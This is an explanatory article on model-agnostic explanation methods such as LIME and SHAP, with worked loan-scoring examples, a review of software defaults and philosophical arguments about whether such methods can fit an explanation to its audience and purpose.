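# Model-agnostic explanation methods and whether they can be sensitive to context

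## What model-agnostic explanation and context mean

Model-agnostic explanation methods explain what a machine learning model does without looking inside it. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to past data, and larger models combine their inputs in so many steps that even the people who built them cannot follow them. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models to help make decisions about people, who often want to know the reasons. Someone using a model-agnostic method sends inputs to the model, records the outputs and summarises how they vary. The two best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs around one case, and SHAP, which divides one output among the inputs.

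These methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on almost any model. It is much less clear whether they can be sensitive to context. A borrower who was refused a loan and a banking regulator may need different explanations of the same decision, and researchers disagree about how far model-agnostic methods can adapt to the person asking.

### Querying a model

In mathematical terms a trained model is a function, f, which takes a description of a case and returns an output, usually a number. To query the model is to pick a description and read off what f returns. Take an invented lender that scores applicants by

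f = 0.5 × income − debt + 2 × years in job,

with money in thousands, and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, debts of 15 and 2 years in the job. The score is 20 − 15 + 4 = 9, and the lender refuses the loan.

This formula is too crude for any real lender to rely on, but it lets a reader see the whole of f and check any explanation against it. Someone using a model-agnostic method can resubmit the application with a different income, or send in a thousand made-up applications, but she sees only the scores that f returns. Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, call this "query access".

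A post-hoc explanation explains a model that has already been trained, without changing it. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), which proposes a standard form for describing explanation methods, contrasts this with ante-hoc explanation, where the same model both predicts and explains. Reading the weights from the lender's formula would be ante-hoc. A local explanation concerns a single output, such as this applicant's 9, and a global explanation concerns the whole model's behaviour. Sokol and Flach place cohort explanations between the two, covering a subgroup such as applicants who are new to their jobs.

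Model-agnostic methods work with any family of models, unlike model-specific methods, though writers define "model-specific" differently. Sokol and Flach use it only for methods tied to one kind of model, such as decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions), and have a separate label for methods that cover a family. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* uses it for any method limited to particular classes of model, which is the simpler and more common usage.

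These labels do not always apply together, although people often write as if they did. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) treats "local" and "post hoc" as synonyms, but a simple surrogate model fitted to imitate a complex one across all its inputs is post-hoc and global. A post-hoc method also need not be model-agnostic. The Contrastive Explanations Method, part of a toolkit from IBM Research, identifies what about a case was enough to produce its classification and what had to be absent. It is local and post-hoc, but *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which describes the toolkit, groups it with methods that generally need access to a model's internals.

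### Four kinds of generality

A method can be general over models, types of data, purposes or audiences. "Model-agnostic" means only that the method is general over models. Sokol and Flach have a separate entry on their form for each kind of generality.

A method that accepts any classifier of black-and-white photographs is general over models but useless on a table of loan applicants. A method that handles photographs, text and tables may still serve only one purpose, such as finding faults, and be no help to a refused applicant deciding what to do next. Sokol and Flach want every method to come with a list of its intended uses, because people who use it for something else may do harm without meaning to. They also ask what background a method requires of its audience, and they separate knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the field in which the model is used. A physician, for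 example, may know a lot about medicine and nothing about machine learning.

Much of the appeal of model-agnostic methods is that separating the explanation from the model also lets the explanation vary in form, vocabulary and detail. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who also created LIME, made this link explicit in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. A team that chooses a model people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, commits itself to one form of explanation and must fix its level of detail in advance. With a separate explanation, the team can keep the same model and present evidence for a prediction, evidence against it, or an account of what would have happened had the input been different. The explanation can use words even if the model represents each word as a long string of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. People also differ in how much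 detail they tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

This is a good argument that tailoring is possible, but it leaves open who does the tailoring and what information they use. The lender's f returns 9 for this applicant regardless of who sends the query or how they plan to use the answer, so facts about the asker have to come from a source other than f.

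### The parts of context

Several groups have published lists of the contextual factors that matter. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK, and its *explaining decisions made with ai summary* gives five: the domain, the impact on the individual, the data, the urgency of the decision and the audience. According to the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*, these came from its own research, particularly with members of the public. The list may change, because the full guidance, ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, has been under review since a new data law came in during June 2025. Beaudouin and colleagues start from the audience, the operational context, the level of harm the system could cause and the legal framework. Cabour and colleagues report another list: users' goals, how users process information and make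 decisions, how critical the decision is, and compliance with regulation.

The lists agree fairly well on audience and stakes. None of them includes the comparison the asker has in mind, which philosophers of explanation would put near the top. A fuller breakdown has five parts: audience, purpose, comparison, domain knowledge and stakes.

Researchers usually describe an audience by role. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles in *Interpretable to Whom?*. Creators build the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make the decisions that it informs. Decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, data-subjects supplied the personal data used to build the model, and examiners audit it. In the paper's loan scenario, the senior staff who set the lending rules are executors, while the clerk who deals with customers is an operator because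 the clerk only passes the decision on. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) studied industry practitioners and identified three roles: model builders, breakers and consumers.

However, a person's role is only a rough guide to the explanation they need. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that doctors and patients could both be "consumers" of a diagnostic model while needing different explanations, and that an auditor might want the same case-by-case detail as a developer without having the developer's training. They therefore describe what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting. A loan officer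 with twenty years' experience may have no formal knowledge of machine learning but a great deal of personal knowledge about who repays, which the label "non-expert" would miss.

It also matters whether a new audience gets new content or only new wording. The system in *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) rewrites a single SHAP explanation as separate texts for a clinician, a patient and a data scientist, and a reviewing step checks that each text preserves the direction and relative size of the contributions. Because the texts differ only in wording, they are useful only if the underlying attribution is what each reader needs.

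Purpose differs from audience, because one person can have several purposes. The same job applicant may, at different times, plan to reapply and suspect discrimination. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) describes Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects, and splits her "why?" into five clusters of questions. According to the paper, most design work up to then had concentrated on two of the five, chiefly by citing the input features behind a particular decision. Sometimes the user's purpose doesn't require the expected explanation at all. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis whose users did not care what had caused the sepsis, since the treatment was the same regardless. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its makers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

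Comparison here means the "rather than" in a question, whether stated or implied. Nyrup and Robinson illustrate it by changing which words are stressed. "Why did you close *the window*?" means why the window and not, say, the door, while "Why did you *close* the window?" means why it is no longer open. The loan applicant's question, "Why did you refuse me?", is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean why you refused me rather than approved me, or why you refused me when you approved my neighbour, and the facts that answer one version may not answer the other. The alternative in such a question is called the foil, and Sokol and Flach recommend letting users ask for an explanation built around a foil they choose.

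What a listener can do with an explanation depends on her domain knowledge. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a model that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using the very simple rule that activity in a certain set of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, no one can connect the rule with anything they know about traffic. If they show the turn-off to a main road that feeds the junction, an engineer understands why the rule works and can guess when it will fail, for instance if roadworks divert the main road. If they show a car park in another part of the city, she knows what the model responds to but not why it should matter. The rule is equally simple in all three cases, but how well she can connect it with the rest of her knowledge varies.

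Stakes cover the harm a mistake could do and the time available to prevent it. Beaudouin and colleagues contrast two explanations of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can take over. Engineers investigating a catastrophic failure need a detailed record of the whole decision process, which would hinder the driver at that moment. High stakes can also be a reason to withhold information. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear that applicants who understand the system well will game it.

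### Explainability relative to audience and purpose

Nyrup and Robinson think that "explainable" has a definite meaning despite the many factors involved, and their framework, explanatory pragmatism, tries to say what that meaning is.

They combine two ideas from the philosophy of science. The first is that explaining is an act of communication, in which somebody conveys information to help an audience understand something. The second is that understanding consists largely in being able to draw the right inferences. If a person had memorised a textbook on computers but couldn't work out that a machine stopped because its hard disk broke, we would hesitate to say that they understood computers.

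Explainability is defined relative to a conversation C, a thing to be explained P (such as a model or one prediction), an explainer S and an audience A. P is explainable by S to A in C to the extent that S can give A information that lets A draw the inferences about P needed for the purposes salient in C. A system therefore has no degree of explainability independent of an audience and a purpose.

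Their refrigerator example shows how the purpose affects what counts as understanding. Mo says he understands how his fridge works, and in everyday conversation this is true, since he can use it to keep food fresh. When the fridge breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there. Mo knows no less than before, but the purpose has shifted from using the fridge to repairing it, which requires inferences that he can't make and supposes Jill can. Whether Jill understands the fridge in this conversation depends on whether she can repair it, not on whether she wants to.

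This last detail distinguishes the account from similar ones. Tomsett and colleagues, like Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), begin with what people in each role want or need to know, whereas Nyrup and Robinson begin with the purposes of whoever is discussing the system. If a lender and a regulator argue about whether the scoring model is explainable to applicants, they may really be arguing about what applicants should be able to do, such as contest a refusal, whether or not any particular applicant wants to. The framework makes this disagreement about values explicit but doesn't resolve it.

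The definition seems too permissive because it rules out no purpose. Nyrup and Robinson consider a model that predicts a patient will not wake from a coma, and relatives who ask why. Suppose the explanation only has to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, and they believe in astrology. Then facts about the position of the stars would make a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that it is true only in that unusual context. In nearly every real one, people also want the story to be accurate, and astrology cannot help with that. They compare the word "tall". A height of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but nobody concludes that height is a matter of opinion. Similarly, once the audience and purpose are fixed, it is an objective question whether a piece of information improves the inferences that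 audience needs to make.

The reply succeeds, I would not say completely, but as far as the charge of "anything goes" is concerned. -->

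## How LIME and SHAP build an explanation from a model's outputs

LIME and SHAP both explain a single output by altering the case, querying the model again and measuring how much the output changes. They differ in which altered cases they try and in how they reduce the results to one number per input. If Nyrup and Robinson are right that an explanation is good only relative to an audience and a purpose, then the audience and purpose must affect some step of this procedure.

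The invented lender's formula is too easy a test, because it only adds things up. Suppose that a rival lender scores applicants by

f = income × years in job ÷ 10,

with income in thousands and approval again at 20. An applicant with an income of 40 and 2 years in the job scores 8, and the lender refuses her. A typical applicant has an income of 60 and 5 years in the job, and scores 30. The two inputs interact, since an extra year in the job adds more to the score of someone with a higher income. Mixing the two people's values gives four cases:

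| Income | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (typical) | 5 (typical) | 30 |
| 40 (applicant's) | 5 (typical) | 20 |
| 60 (typical) | 2 (applicant's) | 12 |
| 40 (applicant's) | 2 (applicant's) | 8 |

Both methods can get an explanation out of these four scores, though not always the same one.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the fact that a short stretch of a curve is often nearly straight. A model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around one case. The explanation of a case x is

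ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

G is a family of models simple enough to show to a person, such as weighted sums or shallow decision trees, and g is one model in G. π_x measures how close any other case is to x. L(f, g, π_x) measures how poorly g approximates f, counting errors near x most heavily. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for example by its number of non-zero weights. The formula therefore selects a model that approximates f well near x and is short enough to read.

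LIME first describes the case in parts a person would recognise. These are words for a text and superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) for a photograph. The description, x′, is a row of 1s, with one entry for each part present.

LIME then makes altered copies by switching some of the ones to zeros, choosing at random how many parts to keep and which. It turns each pattern of ones and zeros, z′, back into an input z that the model accepts, such as the text with some words missing or the photograph with some patches greyed out, and records the model's output, f(z). For a classifier, f(z) is usually the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately.

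Each altered copy gets a weight according to its distance D from the original:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The width σ controls how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance from the original input. As σ increases, the samples that count go from only near-copies of the input to almost all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues use different distance measures for text and images.

The last step is to fit g, which in the paper is a weighted sum of the ones and zeros. L is the total weighted squared error, Σ π_x(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]². Ω is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more, so K limits the length of the explanation. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the parts it kept.

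In the rival lender example, let 1 mean that an input keeps the applicant's value and 0 that it takes the typical value, and let D² be the number of inputs switched to 0. With σ = 1, the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, the two cases with one switched input have weights of 0.37 each, and the typical applicant has a weight of 0.14. The best fit has coefficients of −5.6 for income and −13.6 for years in job. It puts the applicant's score at 7.6 instead of the true 8 because a weighted sum cannot match all four scores.

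Changing σ changes the two numbers, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. As σ shrinks towards zero, they approach −4 and −12, the effects of switching one input while the other stays at the applicant's value. As σ grows, they approach −7 and −15. The mathematics doesn't determine the right σ, and SLDS LMU's *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood* describes the choice of distance and weighting function as largely arbitrary.

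With real data, LIME can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts held out from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset, in which "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

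LIME cannot express some kinds of model behavior. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of patches will explain the label, since the tint is in all of them. The model may also be so irregular that no weighted sum approximates it well, even near the case being explained. To help users check for this, the software reports how much of the variation in the model's outputs the fitted sum reproduces.

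The software also departs from the paper in ways that affect what its output means. According to the LIME package's documentation, its explainer for tables by default draws altered cases from around the average of the training data rather than around the applicant. Closeness to the applicant affects only how much each case counts. The explainer also sorts each numerical column into quarters, so income is reduced to whether it falls in the same quarter as the applicant's. The weight reported for income therefore compares people inside that quarter with people outside it, and does not measure the effect of an extra thousand in income.

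### SHAP

SHAP comes from the game theory problem of dividing a team's winnings fairly when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. In SHAP, the model's inputs are the players, its output is the winnings, and a coalition is any set of inputs that are present while the rest are absent.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all give answers of one form,

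g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁′ + … + φ_M z_M′,

where M is the number of inputs, φ₀ is a base value and every other φ is the contribution of one input. They then asked which contributions a method of this form ought to give.

The main practical difficulty is leaving an input out, because most models cannot run with a blank where the income should be. Lundberg and Lee define the output of a coalition as the model's average output over cases that share the known values and vary in the others. This average is hard to estimate, so most software fills the gaps with values from other cases, as if the inputs were independent. A query may then describe a 19-year-old with 25 years in the job. A cruder shortcut, used in the rival lender's four cases, fills every gap with the average value.

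Suppose we add the inputs one at a time, starting from the typical applicant's score of 30. If we add income first, the score falls from 30 to 20, so income contributes −10. Adding years in job then lowers the score to 8, a contribution of −12. If we add years in job first, the score falls from 30 to 12, a contribution of −18, and adding income then lowers it to 8, a contribution of only −4.

| Order of joining | Income | Years in job | Total |
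|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | −10 | −12 | −22 |
| Years in job first | −4 | −18 | −22 |
| Average | −7 | −15 | −22 |

There is no reason to prefer one order over the other, so the Shapley value averages the two. Income gets −7 and years in job −15, which together account for the whole gap between 30 and 8. The separate effects of −10 and −18 overshoot that gap by 6 points. This excess is the interaction, and averaging splits it evenly between the two inputs. A reader who sees only the averages cannot tell that there was any interaction.

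For any number of inputs the formula is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when only S is present. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs it is always a half. With three, it is a third when i joins first, a third when it joins last, and a sixth for each of the two coalitions in between.

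For a model that only adds up weighted inputs, the order of the inputs does not matter, and each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the first lender's average applicant has an income of 60, debts of 10 and 5 years in the job, for a score of 30. The refused applicant's score of 9 is then the average score plus contributions of −10 for income, −5 for debt and −6 for years in the job. The base value has to be the average score of 30. Lundberg and Lee's statement of this result uses the model's constant term instead, and adding the contributions to that term does not give the applicant's score.

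Lundberg and Lee base their argument for Shapley values on three properties. Local accuracy requires the base value and contributions to add up to the model's actual output. Missingness requires an input that was absent from the original case to get a contribution of zero. Consistency requires that if an input adds at least as much to every coalition in a second model as in the first, its contribution in the second is not lower. Building on earlier results in game theory, they prove that only the Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME with its usual settings does not, since its figure of 7.6 for an applicant who scored 8 falls slightly short of local accuracy.

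The theorem guarantees unique Shapley values only for a given way of turning ones and zeros into model inputs, including the rule for filling in missing features. Two analysts who fill them in using data from different groups of people can therefore each compute the unique Shapley values and get different values for the same applicant. It is also debatable whether the three properties are what every user needs.

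### The cost of an exact answer

Calculating the formula exactly means evaluating every coalition, and M inputs have 2^M coalitions. That is 4 for the rival lender's two inputs, 1,024 for ten inputs and over a million for twenty. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) says the exact calculation is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows. SHAP software therefore estimates the values.

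The most direct way is to sample orders. The program picks a random order, adds the inputs one by one, records how much each changes the output, and repeats. The permutation method in the SHAP library runs through each order forwards and then backwards. For the rival lender, one such cycle covers both possible orders, so it gives exactly −7 and −15. One cycle is also exact for any other model whose inputs interact only in pairs. SHAP's *Permutation explainer* presents the method as suitable for any model, and the method's estimates always add up to the right total, however few queries the user makes.

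Each cycle takes 2 × (M + 1) model evaluations for each case used to fill in missing inputs, where M is the number of inputs. With twenty inputs and 100 such cases, a cycle takes 4,200 evaluations. The library's older interface runs ten cycles by default, so one explanation takes 42,000.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets to the same values through LIME's regression. It drops the penalty Ω and replaces LIME's closeness weights with

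π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ],

where |z′| is the number of inputs present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four inputs, a coalition of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a coalition of two gets 0.125. A nearly empty coalition thus counts as much as a nearly full one, whereas LIME would all but ignore it for being far from the case. When every input is absent, or every input present, the weight is infinite, which forces the fitted sum to match the model exactly at both ends. For the rival lender that fixes the base at 30 and the total at −22, and the regression again returns −7 and −15.

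Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* that methods of this kind always need more queries to be more accurate. Their own method produces an explanation with about as much computation as two evaluations. It uses the internal form of two families of classifier, so it works only on those families.

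### What the user supplies and what the defaults decide

To explain a prediction for one row of tabular data, LIME needs the row, the training data or a summary of it, and a function that returns the model's predictions. Kernel SHAP needs the row, the function and a background dataset, which supplies replacement values for the features left out. The packages have defaults for nearly everything else. *midr* (2025), a paper on another method for explaining black-box models, calls the Python library shap the most widely recognised implementation of SHAP, so shap's defaults probably shape many of the explanations people see. The table compares them with the LIME package's defaults.

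| Setting | LIME for tables | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Numerical columns sorted into quarters | The columns as the model receives them |
| Neighbourhood | Width of 0.75 × √(number of columns) | Weights fixed by the Shapley formula |
| Replacement values | Random draws based on the training data | Rows of the background dataset |
| Inputs kept | 10 | 10 |
| Output explained | The class numbered 1 | The output as it stands, or log-odds on request |
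| Altered cases | 5,000 | 2 × inputs + 2,048, each filled in from every background row |

Neither the LIME nor the SHAP package has a setting for who wants the explanation or what they want it for. Everyone therefore gets the same numbers, apart from sampling noise, unless the analyst changes something. However, several of the settings do bear on context, and the analyst could use them.

Ribeiro and colleagues mention that K, the number of inputs kept in a LIME explanation, could be as large as the user can handle. In their experiments they held K constant and left other values to future work. A decade later, the software defaults to ten inputs for every user.

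Kernel SHAP used to adjust automatically how strictly it selected inputs. Since version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025, it has kept ten by default. For a model with twenty inputs, ten now get a contribution of zero and the other ten account for the whole total. An analyst who upgraded the library and changed nothing else could therefore get a different explanation for the same model and applicant. A zero in the new explanation does not necessarily mean that the model ignores that input.

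The way an explanation represents inputs affects how readers can use their domain knowledge. A loan officer may well think in income brackets, but she is unlikely to think in quartiles of a training set she has never seen. LIME accepts custom brackets, so an analyst could enter the ones the lender's staff use. The SHAP library can group related inputs so that they join and leave coalitions together, which might suit a doctor who regards several blood tests as one sign of kidney function. Someone who knows the audience has to set up these brackets or groups.

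The analyst also chooses which output to explain, and this choice affects whether the explanation addresses the comparison in the user's question. Suppose that a lender's model chooses between approving an application, refusing it and referring it to a member of staff. An explanation of the probability of refusal does not directly answer an applicant who asks why she was refused rather than referred. To answer her, the analyst would have to explain the difference between the probabilities of refusal and referral, which is possible with a prediction function that returns that difference.

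The scale of the output can also mislead. Kernel SHAP can report contributions in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p, because effects often add up more naturally on that scale. A rise from 50% to 60% then appears as 0.41, and a rise from 90% to 95% as 0.75. Statisticians are used to this, but a patient who sees the second bar drawn nearly twice as long as the first will probably conclude, wrongly, that the probability rose more in the second case.

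The method compares the case with a background dataset, which the software may determine without the analyst noticing. By default, the SHAP library's standard component for tabular data uses at most 100 background rows and takes a sample if the analyst supplies more. The library has logged a message when it does this only since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026. Release notes from ModelOriented, a family of R packages, describe a default that draws the background from the cases being explained if there are at least 50 of them and the analyst supplies no background data. A lender who used this default on a file of refused applicants would be comparing each of them with other applicants it had refused.

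Other versions of the two methods have their own defaults. The R version of LIME documented by tidymodels also makes 5,000 altered cases but uses a different measure of distance. A library from the DEEL project makes 150, with a width of 45, and according to its documentation, a width unsuited to the size of the input can push all the weights close to zero. In R, *permshap* calculates exact Shapley values for up to eight inputs and samples beyond that, with 200 background rows. A reader who knows only that an explanation came from LIME or SHAP therefore knows rather little about how it was produced.

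These defaults are useful because a package needs some starting value and a fixed one makes results easier to reproduce. But a default chosen once for all users cannot reflect what a particular user needs, and a user who does not know a setting exists has no reason to change it.

### Removing parts of a prompt

Both methods also work on language models, where the inputs are parts of the prompt: words, sentences or whole documents. To treat a part as absent, the method deletes it or replaces it with a neutral placeholder. The SHAP library takes a model and a "masker", the component that hides inputs, and it has maskers for text as well as tables. SHAP's *Index* also lists wrappers for models that generate text.

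LIME and SHAP explain a numerical output, but a language model returns words, so the analyst needs a wrapper that converts those words into a number. If the model is sorting messages into "complaint" and "other", the wrapper can return the probability of "complaint". For a free-form answer, it can return the probability the model assigns to its original answer after each deletion from the prompt, or it can have the model write a new answer each time and score its similarity to the original. These two measures can disagree because a paraphrase may be improbable as a string of text but still score as almost identical in meaning.

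By default, LIME's text explainer treats a text as a bag of words, which suits language models poorly. When it deletes a word, it deletes every occurrence, so two uses of "not" in different sentences count as one input. The documentation advises turning this setting off for any classifier that uses word order, as language models do. LIME then treats each occurrence as a separate input and replaces it with a placeholder instead of deleting it.

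Prompts also tend to contain repeated information, which makes the choice of method matter more. For example, a contract might give the due date in two clauses, and a model might have a 0.9 probability of answering a question about the date correctly with either clause or both, and 0.1 with neither. Deleting one clause doesn't change the probability, so LIME with a very small σ gives both clauses a weight near zero. Shapley values give each clause 0.4, because the first clause added raises the probability by 0.8, the second adds nothing, and each clause comes first in half of the orderings. The LIME weights are more useful to an editor who wants to know whether she can safely cut a clause, but someone checking where the answer came from needs the Shapley values, since two zeros would suggest that the model had not used the contract.

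SHAP needs more queries as the number of parts grows. For a prompt of 200 words, one cycle of the permutation method takes 402 queries and ten cycles take 4,020, if each hidden word has a single replacement. Kernel SHAP uses 2,448 by default, and LIME uses 5,000 regardless of the prompt's length. Each query is a full run of the language model, which is far slower than scoring a row in a table. Some commercial services return text without probabilities. The analyst then has to estimate the probabilities by repeating each query, and twenty repeats would turn the 402 queries into 8,040.

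Dividing the prompt into larger parts takes far fewer queries. If the analyst divides the same prompt into ten sentences, one cycle takes 22 queries, and she could try all 1,024 combinations with less than a quarter of the queries LIME uses by default. The explanation would then show which sentence mattered, but not which word in it.

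## The argument that general methods leave context out, and the replies

If the lack of a setting for the person asking belongs to the whole approach, and not just to the LIME and SHAP packages, it supports a short argument against general methods:

1. A model-agnostic method receives only a model, a case and some data, so it returns the same output in every context.
2. Some pairs of contexts need different explanations of the same decision.
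3. Therefore, in at least one context of each such pair, the method's output is not the explanation that people need.

The conclusion follows if "different" in the second premise means that no single explanation would be adequate in both contexts. It is harder to settle whether the premises are true, because each is almost trivially true on one reading and doubtful on another.

### Same model, same case, same output

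The first premise is true of any method whose settings are fixed. The method's output is a function m(f, x, D, s) of the model f, the case x, the background data D and the settings s. None of these inputs represents the person asking. If an applicant and a regulator both ask about the rival lender's score of 8, and the analyst doesn't change the settings, SHAP gives both of them −7 for income and −15 for years in the job.

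This objection also applies to methods that are not model-agnostic. A program that examined the model's internals would have no input for context either. A model that people can read directly has the same problem, since the first lender's formula has the same three weights whoever reads it. So generality across models did not cause the omission, and a lender could not fix it by switching to a method built for one kind of model.

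If "method" means SHAP as a whole, before its settings are chosen, the premise is false. An analyst who learns that the regulator is asking can change the setting s, which changes the output. A critic can reply that the analyst then supplies the context and the method only does arithmetic. That is fair, but a critic who says this accepts that the method can use what the analyst knows.

### Different needs and one long answer

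The second premise has plenty of support. In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) imagines that a model diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. His doctor, Jill, wants to understand the disease so that she can spot warning signs in later patients, and an explanation in terms of gene activity and cells may satisfy her. Jack wants to treat his condition, preferably by changing his habits, so he needs an explanation in terms of more familiar bodily functions.

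Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four kinds of explanation by what each would help people change. Diagnostic explanations expose the mechanism inside a model, and explication explanations make its output understandable to people. Expectation explanations give stable generalisations about how the model behaves. Role explanations justify using the model by describing its place in a wider social setting. Yao holds that none of the four can replace another. A developer hunting for a fault and an official deciding whether to keep the system would therefore need different kinds of explanation, even if they had the same training.

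In medicine, explanation methods are good descriptive tools, but many of the people involved want causal information that the methods often cannot provide, according to *Explainable AI in healthcare*. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) also finds no explicit agreement on the foundations of medical explanation, so the field has not settled what such an explanation should contain.

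However, the second premise does not follow from different needs alone. One long output might contain both answers, and each reader could pick out the part she wanted. This works well for the rival lender. The applicant can see from the table of four scores that five years in her job would have got her approved on her present income, and an auditor can see that the two inputs interact.

A model with twenty inputs would need a table of over a million rows, and even that would cover only one comparison case. Only a complete record of f is certain to contain every answer that queries can give, and people could not read that in the first place. Someone then has to select from it, and selecting well takes knowledge that the reader may not have. An applicant who sees −4, −7 and −10 listed for her income needs to know what was held fixed for each figure before she can choose the one that answers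 her question. If she cannot choose, then by Nyrup and Robinson's definition the list has not explained much to her, because it does not help her draw the inferences she needs.

Extra material can also do harm. The full record that crash investigators need would hinder the driver of a semi-autonomous car, and a lender that fears applicants will game its model may show a regulator details that it would keep from them. In cases like these, a combined answer would be too long or reveal too much, so the second premise holds. It fails where two short, clearly labelled answers fit on one page. Several formal results are attempts to specify exactly where no single explanation can serve every purpose, but the argument needs only one pair of contexts that need different explanations, and the driver and crash investigator provide it.

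### Universality as a virtue

The argument so far does not link the problem to generality over models in particular. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, find a link in the habits of the people who design and publish explanation methods. They draw on feminist epistemology, whose proponents hold that what people know depends partly on their social position. These philosophers distrust claims to a "view from nowhere" but accept that some views are less false than others.

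Hancox-Li and Kumar first object that researchers treat universality as a virtue. Papers on new methods list properties, or axioms, described as desirable, and Hancox-Li and Kumar ask, "Desirable to whom? For what purposes?" Many researchers then prove that only one method satisfies all the axioms, as Lundberg and Lee did for SHAP, and treat its uniqueness as a reason to use it. But the method is unique only if one insists on every axiom. Even in game theory, where the Shapley value used in SHAP comes from, mathematicians described some of the axioms as "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent".

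Hancox-Li and Kumar acknowledge a good reason for working from axioms. When an explanation looks wrong, it is often unclear whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. A proof guarantees that the method has a certain property regardless of how any example looks, but it cannot provide a reason for a particular reader to want that property.

Local accuracy, the requirement that contributions add up to the model's output, can help one reader and mislead another. It suits models that add up weighted inputs, but the rival lender's model multiplies instead. Someone who has to divide the applicant's shortfall of 22 points between two causes needs figures that add up, and −7 and −15 do. But the applicant might take −15 to mean that she would gain 15 points by matching the typical time in a job, when she would gain only 12, as her score rose from 8 to 20. Hancox-Li and Kumar say that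 imposing such axioms is a choice with consequences that the mathematics tends to hide, not that it is always bad.

They go too far when they say that SHAP's creators, Lundberg and Lee, present it as embodying universally desirable principles. Their evidence is a sentence in which Lundberg and Lee hope that "common principles about model interpretation can inform the development of future methods", which is a milder claim. The theorem is also conditional. If you want these three properties, you must use Shapley values. The criticism applies better to later users who omit that condition.

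The argument also applies to how researchers test their methods. According to Hancox-Li and Kumar, a typical paper proposes a method, shows that it has certain properties, runs it on some datasets and checks that the results make sense. Some papers add a user study, but the participants often come from online survey sites and learn little about why anyone made the prediction or what the explanation is for. A method can pass all these stages without anyone finding out whether it helps someone who was refused a loan.

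### Modules and the portability trap

Their other main objection concerns modularity. Programmers are taught to hide details behind a simple interface, so that other people can use a component without knowing how it works. This is good design for a component that sorts a list, but an explanation package also hides choices that affect what the explanation means, such as the comparison data and the number of inputs it keeps. Hancox-Li and Kumar cite user research in which many data scientists trusted SHAP's charts but could not describe what the charts showed.

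Hancox-Li and Kumar connect this with what Selbst and co-authors, writing about fairness software in 2019, named the "portability trap". People fall into the trap when they assume they can move a technical solution from the setting it was built for to another. Suppose a team writes a module for a hiring system to ensure that equal shares of men and women get an interview. A court later adds the module to a system that recommends who should get bail. The code runs without an error because its makers removed everything specific to hiring so that others could reuse it. But equal interview rates and equal release rates are different goals, and mistakes cause different harms in each setting. Nothing in the module indicates this difference, and the court may assume that the module is suitable because it runs.

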